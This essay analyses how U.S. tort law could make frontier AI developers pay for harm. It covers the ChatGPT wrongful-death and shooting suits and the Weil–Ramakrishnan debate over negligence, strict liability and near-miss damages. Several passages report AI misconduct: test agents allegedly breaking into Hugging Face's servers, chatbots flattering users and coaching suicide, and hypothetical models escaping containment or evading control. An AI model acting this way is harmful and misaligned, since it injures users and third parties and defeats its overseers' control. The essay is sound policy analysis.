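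Some of the most useful rulings so far concern advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a stock scam sued over Facebook and Instagram ads, one of which appeared to feature the television investor Kevin O'Leary. On 24 March 2026 a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped make the ads. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thought the decision should worry many company boards. In a companion case, *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained instead that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and the defence succeeded. The *Bouck* plaintiffs also lost in the end, because the court found that federal securities law displaced their claims (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

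The same federal court had held in 2024 that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI only to moderate users' posts, a case discussed in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. These decisions are reasonably consistent if the question is who created the harmful material. On that view, the defence is weak for a chatbot's own words, and weaker still for a model that breaks into a server, because nobody has published anything.

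### The First Amendment

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that holding it liable would violate its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, in this case the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech, according to National Law Review. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism, but she left room for them to make a better argument later.

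OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in the litigation over the Florida State shooting. A victim's widow replied that the amendment cannot shield the company's conduct (*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Law360). In a dispute over children's social-media feeds, a federal judge in California held that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech (*Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, Law360). That ruling helps plaintiffs somewhat, but it concerned choosing which posts to show, which is different from writing an answer.

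Free speech would be a poor defence to a claim over a containment failure. It could be a stronger defence if a model explained to a user how to make a weapon, because the developer would argue that it had only supplied information.

### What the social-media trials tested

Before any jury had considered a chatbot's design, plaintiffs tried the same strategy against social media companies. Section 230 protects the companies from suits over users' posts, so the plaintiffs sued over features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl sent the Los Angeles cases to trial. Three months later a federal judge let a Kentucky school district's claims proceed, finding evidence of defects sufficiently independent of content, according to MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026).

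In March 2026, the first Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman, now 20, who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case brought by the state. Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. Google said YouTube would appeal too, and Meta also planned to challenge the New Mexico result, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported.

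Six million dollars is a very small sum for Meta, but thousands of similar suits are pending. The company settled with state attorneys general in August. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, making many of the same allegations.

The verdicts show that juries will blame a company for how it designed its software, but it is not yet clear that appeal courts will agree. In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court sided with the plaintiffs on Section 230, a decision that severely limits the defence in that state, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog (*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, 2026). But Google has since used Section 230 to defeat, at least for now, a suit over scam apps in its store (*Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, Law360).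 Suing over design also has limited relevance to safety. According to Mondaq, plaintiffs now attack chatbots' human-like design, persistent memory and interactions meant to keep users engaged. A developer could change all of these without getting better at containing its AI systems.

### How a voluntary practice gains legal weight

Nobody has written down what reasonable care means for a frontier developer, so a jury has to work it out from evidence, and some of the best evidence is what other companies do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Suppose four developers run hacking tests only on isolated machines, and a fifth leaves its machines online. If the fifth company's model escapes, the plaintiff can call an engineer from one of the other four to testify that isolation was normal, affordable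 and effective. The fifth company could then have to pay damages for skipping a precaution that no law required.

A developer can follow industry custom and still be held liable. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. An entire industry can be careless, and that is a real possibility in frontier AI because so few companies develop it.

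A company's own safety policy can also become evidence. Courts usually let jurors see such a policy, though breaking it is not automatically negligent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a plaintiff can read a developer's promises before filing suit. The *Lines* complaint goes further with a claim of "negligent undertaking", the theory that someone who takes on a protective task must do it carefully. A company's lawyers may respond by making the policy vague. Laws that specify what a framework must cover reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

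Official rules carry more weight. Breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred can be conclusive evidence of negligence. Obeying the rules is usually necessary to avoid liability but not enough, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. Plaintiffs' lawyers are likely to quote SB 53's findings, which state that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

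The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI rules, does not bind an American jury. But an expert witness could cite it to show that a precaution was well known and practical, which would be especially awkward for a developer that had signed it. The White House accord, also voluntary, could be used in the same way. After an accident, a signatory that had neglected its promise to monitor its models might have to explain that to a jury.

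This is probably the best way for tort law to influence the catastrophic-risk practices. That is still mostly a prediction, because the first large group of cases concerns conversations with chatbots, not escaped models or stolen weights.

### Documents, delay and settlement

If a claim survives the motion to dismiss, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath. For a developer, this disclosure may be worse than the damages. An email exchange in which a manager refused an engineer's request for an isolated test network would be valuable evidence of breach and would probably end up in the newspapers. The school district's case against the social-media companies survived because the district had testimony and internal documents of this sort.

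The prospect of disclosure may also lead a developer to prefer not to test for dangers at all. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and concludes that advance regulation is urgently needed.

Many cases take several years to go from filing to final judgment, and some take decades, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues. The federal social-media suits were consolidated in 2022, and their first trials were scheduled for 2026, according to *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. *Raine* began in August 2025, and the order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with similar suits the following February. By a July hearing, lawyers expected the number of suits to double to at least 50, and MLex reported that the litigation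 could last for years.

The parties spend much of the time arguing over questions unrelated to safety. A woman sued xAI in January 2026 over nude images of her that its Grok model had allegedly allowed users to create. In July the parties were still disputing whether a court in New York or Texas should hear the case (*Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, Mealey's, 2026). In another suit against xAI, the parties have disputed whether the company's terms of service bound users, according to KQED. By the time a jury hears about a model's design, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

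Delay puts some pressure on a defendant, which has to pay lawyers and hand over files long before any verdict. It also encourages both sides to settle, as they do in the vast majority of viable tort claims. A settlement can cost a company a lot of money, but it leaves no ruling on what reasonable care requires. TikTok and Snap settled before the Los Angeles trial for undisclosed sums. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was defective.

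## Wrongful-death suits over chatbots and what companies changed

Most tort claims against frontier developers so far come from people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 of these suits before September 2026, most of them over ChatGPT, and reported 30 more filed on 2 September. Another five from October bring the total above 65. Character.AI and Google have agreed to settle some of the oldest suits. Nine states have also sued OpenAI. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases by early December 2026, so claims about the companies' conduct remain allegations unless a company has admitted them.

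### Suits by users and their families

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two co-founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), her lawyers call it the first U.S. wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, after the judge's early ruling on product liability and free speech.

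Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. They also argue, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports, that OpenAI already had technology to stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review. They say the company used it against people seeking copyrighted material but not in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

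Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over deaths and three by survivors. They concern GPT-4o, which the plaintiffs say flattered users, imitated human empathy and stored intimate details to keep people talking to it. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of rushing the model out without adequate safeguards in order to dominate the market.

On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco court grouped 12 of the California cases to be handled together. OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, presumably because theirs was the oldest case and they had the most to lose by waiting. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. By July the group had grown to about two dozen, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*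 reports that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide.

The legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October. Three of them concern harm to the user, and Tech Justice Law (2026) expects these to join the San Francisco group:

- Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after what his family calls months of philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.
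- Mariah Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and says ChatGPT's manipulation led to psychosis.
- Garrett Works had wanted a reliable source of information, and makes a similar claim.

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice. A Florida pastor says it led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

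OpenAI generally replies that initial filings often leave out important circumstances and that people should reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. That could take a long time. Habib's father was still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December.

### Victims who were not users

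If someone used an AI model to cause a catastrophe, most of the victims would be people who had never used the model. Lawsuits by non-users are therefore important here, even though there are few of them.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss that case because of the state one, but he refused on 13 April 2026 (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He found that the state case would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death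 suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). His ruling doesn't address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

In Tech Justice Law's fourth October suit, James Gates, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife work out how to kill him, *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University test whether a developer must warn anyone about a dangerous user. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, sued in federal court in May 2026. In her complaint, summarised in AI Law Wiki's *News-May-12-2026* (2026), she calls for guardrails that would alert the police when a user seems to be planning imminent harm to the public. Florida authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman information about timing, location, weapons and ammunition. OpenAI responded that the chatbot gave factual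 answers based on widely available information and did not encourage the attack. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

OpenAI has pleaded ignorance in the widow's case, but it would find that much harder to do over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, allegedly killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of one complaint. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

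Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 other people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in San Francisco federal court in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended calling the Canadian police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was "absolutely false", that the investigators report to him, not Lehane, and that public relations played no part. No court has ruled on the dispute, but OpenAI accepts that it flagged the account and did not call the police, and Altman has apologised to the town for that.

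### The state suits

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit, which also names Altman, alleges that he and the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning of its dangers. Three months later a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting.

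Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. The states use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it claimed its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the evidence cited includes whistleblowers' warnings, rushed safety testing, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The complaints also mention the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa's includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

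A state that sues for deception usually doesn't have to prove that a conversation caused a death, which is the hardest part of a wrongful-death case. It can concentrate on what the company told the public and what it knew. False promises about testing or monitoring can therefore be expensive for a company.

The sums could also be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta's August settlement with the states over children's safety was worth $18 billion. That is 3,000 times the first Los Angeles jury's award against Meta and YouTube. The state suits also look fairly durable. Eight of the nine attorneys general are Republicans, and the White House's campaign against state AI laws did not stop them from suing.

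### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives the dates of the parental controls and the planned trusted-contact feature. Information about most of the other changes comes from the companies' announcements at the time.

| Date | Change | Suits at about that time | Other pressure at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces pop-ups that direct users who mention self-harm to a crisis line | *Garcia* | National press coverage of the death |
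| August 2025 | OpenAI explains how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis and promises parental controls | *Raine*, filed the same day | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls, which include safety alerts to parents | *Raine* continues | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies about their chatbots |
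| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Seven new suits against OpenAI | California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and restricting accounts that seem to belong to minors | Character.AI and Google agree to settle *Garcia* | California's law takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and says adults will soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify | The San Francisco court groups 12 cases | The Tumbler Ridge shooting |
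| April 2026 | OpenAI sets out when it notifies the police, and says it has strengthened its safeguards | First Tumbler Ridge suits | Florida's criminal investigation, announced by May |

### How much the suits caused

The best evidence that the suits led companies to make changes is OpenAI's post on the day the Raines filed. The company must have been working on some of its contents already, but the date is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Parental controls followed about a month later. The suit probably brought them forward, although OpenAI was also hearing from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose cooperation it needed for a corporate restructuring.

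Character.AI said it ended open-ended chats with minors because of news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation deserves some skepticism, since a company facing lawsuits has reason not to credit the plaintiffs. But Meta, which was not a defendant in these cases, also announced parental controls for teenagers' chats with AI characters in October 2025. Press coverage and regulators can evidently prompt this kind of change at a company that is not facing a wrongful-death suit.

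The lawsuits only partly explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. They made keeping the model riskier, but the company already wanted to replace it. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early August 2025, before *Raine*, when it launched GPT-5. It brought the model back within days because users complained. When it withdrew GPT-4o again in February, it said that only a tiny share of users still chose it.

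The lawsuits, news coverage and pressure from legislators were connected. The Raines' complaint gave reporters long extracts from Adam's conversations. His father and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and Garcia campaigned for the California law. A lawsuit can therefore change a product years before a verdict by giving other people the evidence they need to apply their own pressure.

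On this evidence, the suits probably sped up the crisis responses and parental controls by months. They were one of several causes of the age checks and a minor cause of GPT-4o's withdrawal. The clearer statement about calling the police followed a mass shooting and a public apology, so the April suits were probably not the main reason for it.

### Which changes bear on catastrophic risk

Parental controls, age checks and trusted contacts protect the user. They may save lives, but they would not help contain a model that escapes from a test or stop an adult who wants help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's new evaluations, which simulate long conversations about mental health, are slightly more relevant to these dangers. Safeguards can weaken over a long conversation on any subject, and engineers who learn to test for this can use the method elsewhere.

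OpenAI showed that a developer can retire a popular model over its users' objections when it withdrew GPT-4o. But it gave two weeks' notice and had a replacement ready. In an emergency, it might have to shut a model down within an hour, without a replacement.

The shooting cases matter for catastrophic risk because stopping a user who is planning an attack takes the same steps whether the user is asking about rifles or pathogens. The developer has to notice the conversation, have a competent person review it, decide whether to call the police, and keep the user from returning under another name. At Tumbler Ridge, the developer did notice the conversation. The alleged failures were deciding not to call the police and missing the user's second account.

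Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, gives an example even closer to catastrophic misuse. OpenAI had apparently flagged a man's account over mass-casualty weapons, and a human reviewer then restored it. If that is accurate, fixing the problem would have required better-trained reviewers and a rule that a second person must approve restoring such an account, rather than more automatic scanning.

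Lawsuits did not create this monitoring. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, two months before the Raines sued and when it had little experience of litigation over chatbot violence. But the suits can change how seriously the company takes an alert. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, and by April 2026 it had made the firmer promise that "we notify law enforcement".

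Fear of creating evidence can discourage developers from monitoring as well as testing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong case largely because OpenAI looked at the account and recorded what it found, whereas in the Florida State case OpenAI can say that it did not know. The Raines, however, want to hold OpenAI liable for failing to use the tools it had. No court has yet settled whether that argument holds, but if courts accept it, ignorance will stop being a good defence and developers will have a reason to keep monitoring.

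Calling the police more often can also harm innocent users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If OpenAI wrongly reported just one user in a million each week, police forces would receive about 900 false reports a week, and officers would visit some innocent people because of a short story they were writing. Kwon says the company's investigators try to balance warning signs against privacy. Tim Marple, who worked on that team in 2024, objects that only the people who profit from these systems are checking them. A jury might eventually decide whether one decision was reasonable, but it would not supervise the thousands of decisions made afterward.

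All of this monitoring targets customers, so it would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer. A developer could respond to the shooting suits by building an excellent police-referral team and still monitor its internal tests poorly.

The chatbot suits could have their broadest effect on how companies review models before release. Several plaintiffs allege that OpenAI skipped meaningful safety testing to release GPT-4o quickly. The family of Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide, is asking for a court order as well as damages, according to Tech Justice Law. If internal documents show that executives refused to give safety staff more time, a large verdict could make executives more willing to heed later warnings, including those about hacking or biological weapons.

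## Whether damages can deter a catastrophe

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the catastrophe happened, its victims could recover no more than the $500 billion the company is worth. The developer therefore faces an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year, or 5 per cent of the expected harm, and other people bear the rest.

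Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. If better containment and outside review cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk, they would spare the public $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $250 million. A developer considering only the money would refuse. Even that 5 per cent share is too high, since it assumes that the victims win every case and collect at once.

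People who work for the developer already have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including that it might kill them, and damages add little to those reasons. If a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, it would pay no more in damages for one ten times worse.

### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts collect the missing 95 per cent through punitive damages in accidents the developer can afford to pay for. Courts add these damages to compensation for the victim's loss in order to punish and deter. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse, the jury would estimate the larger risk the developer had taken and charge the developer for the part that no victim could ever collect. Such a "near miss" would still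 have to injure someone or damage something, because otherwise nobody could sue.

The imaginary developer leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm uncovered each year. If a near miss happens once every 10 years, the damages awarded for each one have to cover 10 years of that expected harm.

| One near miss every | Punitive damages needed each time | Share of the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | $47.5 billion | 9.5% |
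| 10 years | $95 billion | 19% |
| 50 years | $475 billion | 95% |
| 100 years | $950 billion | 190% |

The plan works well at the top of the table but fails at the bottom, where the developer could not pay the damages even for a near miss. The problem already appears at 50 years. A company that has just paid $475 billion for a near miss has $25 billion left, so a real catastrophe the following year could cost it at most $25 billion more.

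On the AXRP podcast, Weil gives the example of a system that caused some ordinary harm but also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a jury using that figure would arrive at about $81 billion, nearly all of it for the extinction risk. Tort awards value lives somewhat lower, which Weil considers a mistake.

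Under his formula, the jury would consider both the size of the uncollectable risk and how much the precautions that would have prevented this accident would have reduced that risk. An escape from a badly isolated test machine would score highly on the second factor, because isolating the machine prevents both small and large escapes. A chatbot's bad advice about a rash would score close to zero, however much it hurt the patient. This makes the plan much more relevant to safety than ordinary damages are.

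### Whether developers should pay even when they were careful

Weil also wants frontier developers to be strictly liable under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds nuclear waste to the comparison, on the ground that a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful.

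Weil objects to negligence mainly because the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, there may be none, and Weil doubts that courts would consider releasing the model careless in itself. Strict liability would make the developer weigh the decision to release too. He told AXRP that a company that sees a one in a million chance of extinction should be willing to wait six months for better tools. Negligence suits probably do less to encourage delaying a release than any other practice for reducing catastrophic risk.

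His second objection is about causation. A plaintiff who proves that the developer skimped on testing must still show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace why the model behaved as it did.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability and thinks Weil underrates it. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts also tend to require less proof of causation when the carelessness is plain. In a federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the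 act caused it.

Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, but found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is good evidence that courts could treat a reckless release as negligence, though no jury has yet had to decide whether releasing a popular and useful model was careless in itself.

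His stronger objection to strict liability concerns bankruptcy. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster ruins the company, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it some chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care and owes nothing. The general counsel can then tell the chief executive that good testing might save the company, which they could not argue under strict liability.

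His more detailed example partly supports his argument. In it, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the totals, calculated from his figures for cost and risk.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
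| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Each total adds the cost of the programme to the expected damage, and the developer's total counts damage only up to $5 billion. Under strict liability the developer buys the basic programme, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. If a jury in a negligence case would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing. That is less than the $60 million total for the basic programme, so it upgrades. But if the jury would insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected payout of $50 million, so it stays with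 the basic programme. Negligence does better than strict liability here, but it can't make a company spend more on avoiding damages than it expects to lose.

Weil's punitive damages would partly solve this problem. If the developer in the two-release example has $500 billion, the uncollectable part of the risk is $5 billion for the safer release and $45 billion for the more dangerous one, so a jury would award much more in punitive damages for the more dangerous release after a near miss. Ramakrishnan's bankruptcy objection therefore applies mainly to strict liability without Weil's extra damages. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published model legislation in July 2026 that would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026), but strict liability for the catastrophe itself cannot recover money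 that the developer does not have.

### Objections to charging for near misses

Juries may have no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is, but Weil argues that they already set damages for pain, which is no easier, and that rough estimates will do as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. The jury also has to decide only how risky the developer should have thought this system was when releasing it, which is a narrower question than how likely AI is to end humanity. The way the system failed is some evidence of how risky it should have seemed.

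Rough estimates of damages work less well near the limit of what a company can pay. Suppose the right award is $475 billion, but half of juries would award $200 billion and the other half $750 billion. The average award would be correct, but a developer worth $500 billion would pay only $350 billion on average, because it would pay the low award in full and go bankrupt after paying $500 billion of the high one.

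A developer might also suppress the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it could train a model never to touch small companies' servers, which would prevent most lawsuits but wouldn't make the model any easier to shut down. Weil accepts that this could happen, which is why he wants juries to give so much weight to whether preventing the small accident would also help prevent the large one. That should remove the reward for some cosmetic fixes, but it doesn't help if a fix prevents every near miss, because no case then reaches a jury. He also concedes that the plan would not work very well if near misses are rare, or if executives expect them to be.

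Current law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so they are not available against a developer that was careful or merely careless. The Constitution also limits their size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards would be valid if they exceeded the victim's ordinary damages by more than a single-digit ratio. At nine to one, a $95 billion award would require an accident that had already done more than $10 billion of harm, which is too much to count as a near miss.

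Courts could in principle loosen the recklessness rule, but they can only decide cases as they arise, whereas a legislature could tell developers in advance what they would owe. Weil's plan therefore probably needs a statute, though a state legislature could pass one even if Congress did nothing.

The plan also gives developers a very strong incentive to keep accidents secret. A developer that expects to pay $95 billion over an accident that cost the victim $2 million would have a financial reason to offer the victim $1 billion to keep quiet.

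### Ramakrishnan's case against relying on lawsuits

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* headed "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He thought then that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. They are now emerging, he writes in his 2026 article, and he no longer thinks liability can be the main way of governing frontier AI. His central argument has five steps:

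1. The worst risks, such as a model that evades human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood, so learning about them is probably the most urgent task.
2. Society has to rely on the developers to do much of this work, because they have most of the expertise and the technology.
3. A developer that finds a danger creates evidence against itself. The evidence can help a plaintiff prove what caused an injury, and it can show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages.
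4. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation not to look, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers face no comparable regulator.
5. Liability on its own therefore discourages the research that society most needs.

The third step is the most open to dispute. A record of careful testing is also a developer's best defence, and a company with no records will look careless to a jury. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this but thinks the danger of creating evidence often matters more. He has no measurements from AI companies. DuPont's workshops on avoiding a paper trail fit his view, and so does OpenAI's position in the shooting cases, where the company is most exposed over the account it had reviewed.

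The California and New York laws make the fourth step slightly outdated, but their small fines do little to outweigh a fear of punitive damages.

Lawsuits also make information public. Ramakrishnan cites research in which private suits helped to start car recalls, and studies that found reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the financial cost did. But a lawsuit exposes a danger after somebody has been hurt. That helps with a faulty brake, which will injure more people if nobody fixes it, but much less with a catastrophe.

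Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, strangers can run the model on their own machines and the developer has no log of what they do, so the victim of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Both rules therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court can at least count that choice against the developer if the victim does prove that the attacker used its model.

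Ramakrishnan adds that a lawsuit can make a desperate company more dangerous. A developer worth $500 billion might expect to owe $700 billion for an accident, in a case that will last three years, so its shareholders expect to lose everything. It could rush out a new model with a one in four chance of earning $400 billion and a three in four chance of causing a second disaster. If the model succeeds, the company can pay its victims and the shareholders keep $200 billion. If it fails, the shareholders are no worse off, because they would have lost everything anyway. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Negligence law restrains it a little, because a jury deciding whether the developer was careless the first time may hear how it behaved afterwards.

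He suggests several changes a legislature could make. A developer could owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose an accident, or if it had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had used no independent evaluators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer took. The last rule would give directors a personal reason to adopt precautions that other developers take voluntarily. He still doubts that these changes would fully remove the incentive not to look for risks, and he concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let independent people check that they have.

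Weil responds to proposals for regulation by arguing that officials don't know how to make an AI system safe, so it is better to make the companies work it out. This argument is weaker against Ramakrishnan's proposal than against most regulators' plans, because an official can require a developer to hire outside testers and hand over the results without knowing in advance what the testers will find. Weil doesn't oppose such rules, provided they leave people free to sue. The two professors disagree mainly about how well lawsuits can deter a catastrophe. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, and this limit supports Ramakrishnan's position because Weil's way around it depends on frequent near misses, honest reporting and a change in the law.

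### Who could sue over the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is the natural plaintiff, but its loss may have been purely financial, which negligence law rarely covers. Ramakrishnan describes a very similar hypothetical case in which a malfunctioning model keeps entering a company's database. The model destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that the company has no remedy under existing tort law. He cites a 2003 decision in which California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had not damaged its computers. A person who did what the model did might violate the federal computer-fraud statute.

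In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the complete records of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI was not obliged to do either, and had agreed to neither when the article appeared. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued.

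Delangue described the break-in as the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed OpenAI for not properly isolating its test environment. The Next Web considers Delangue's account the more expensive one for OpenAI, which is probably true in a public argument about who should pay for new defences. But the researchers' account would be worse for OpenAI in a negligence case, because a badly configured test is a simple, avoidable mistake.

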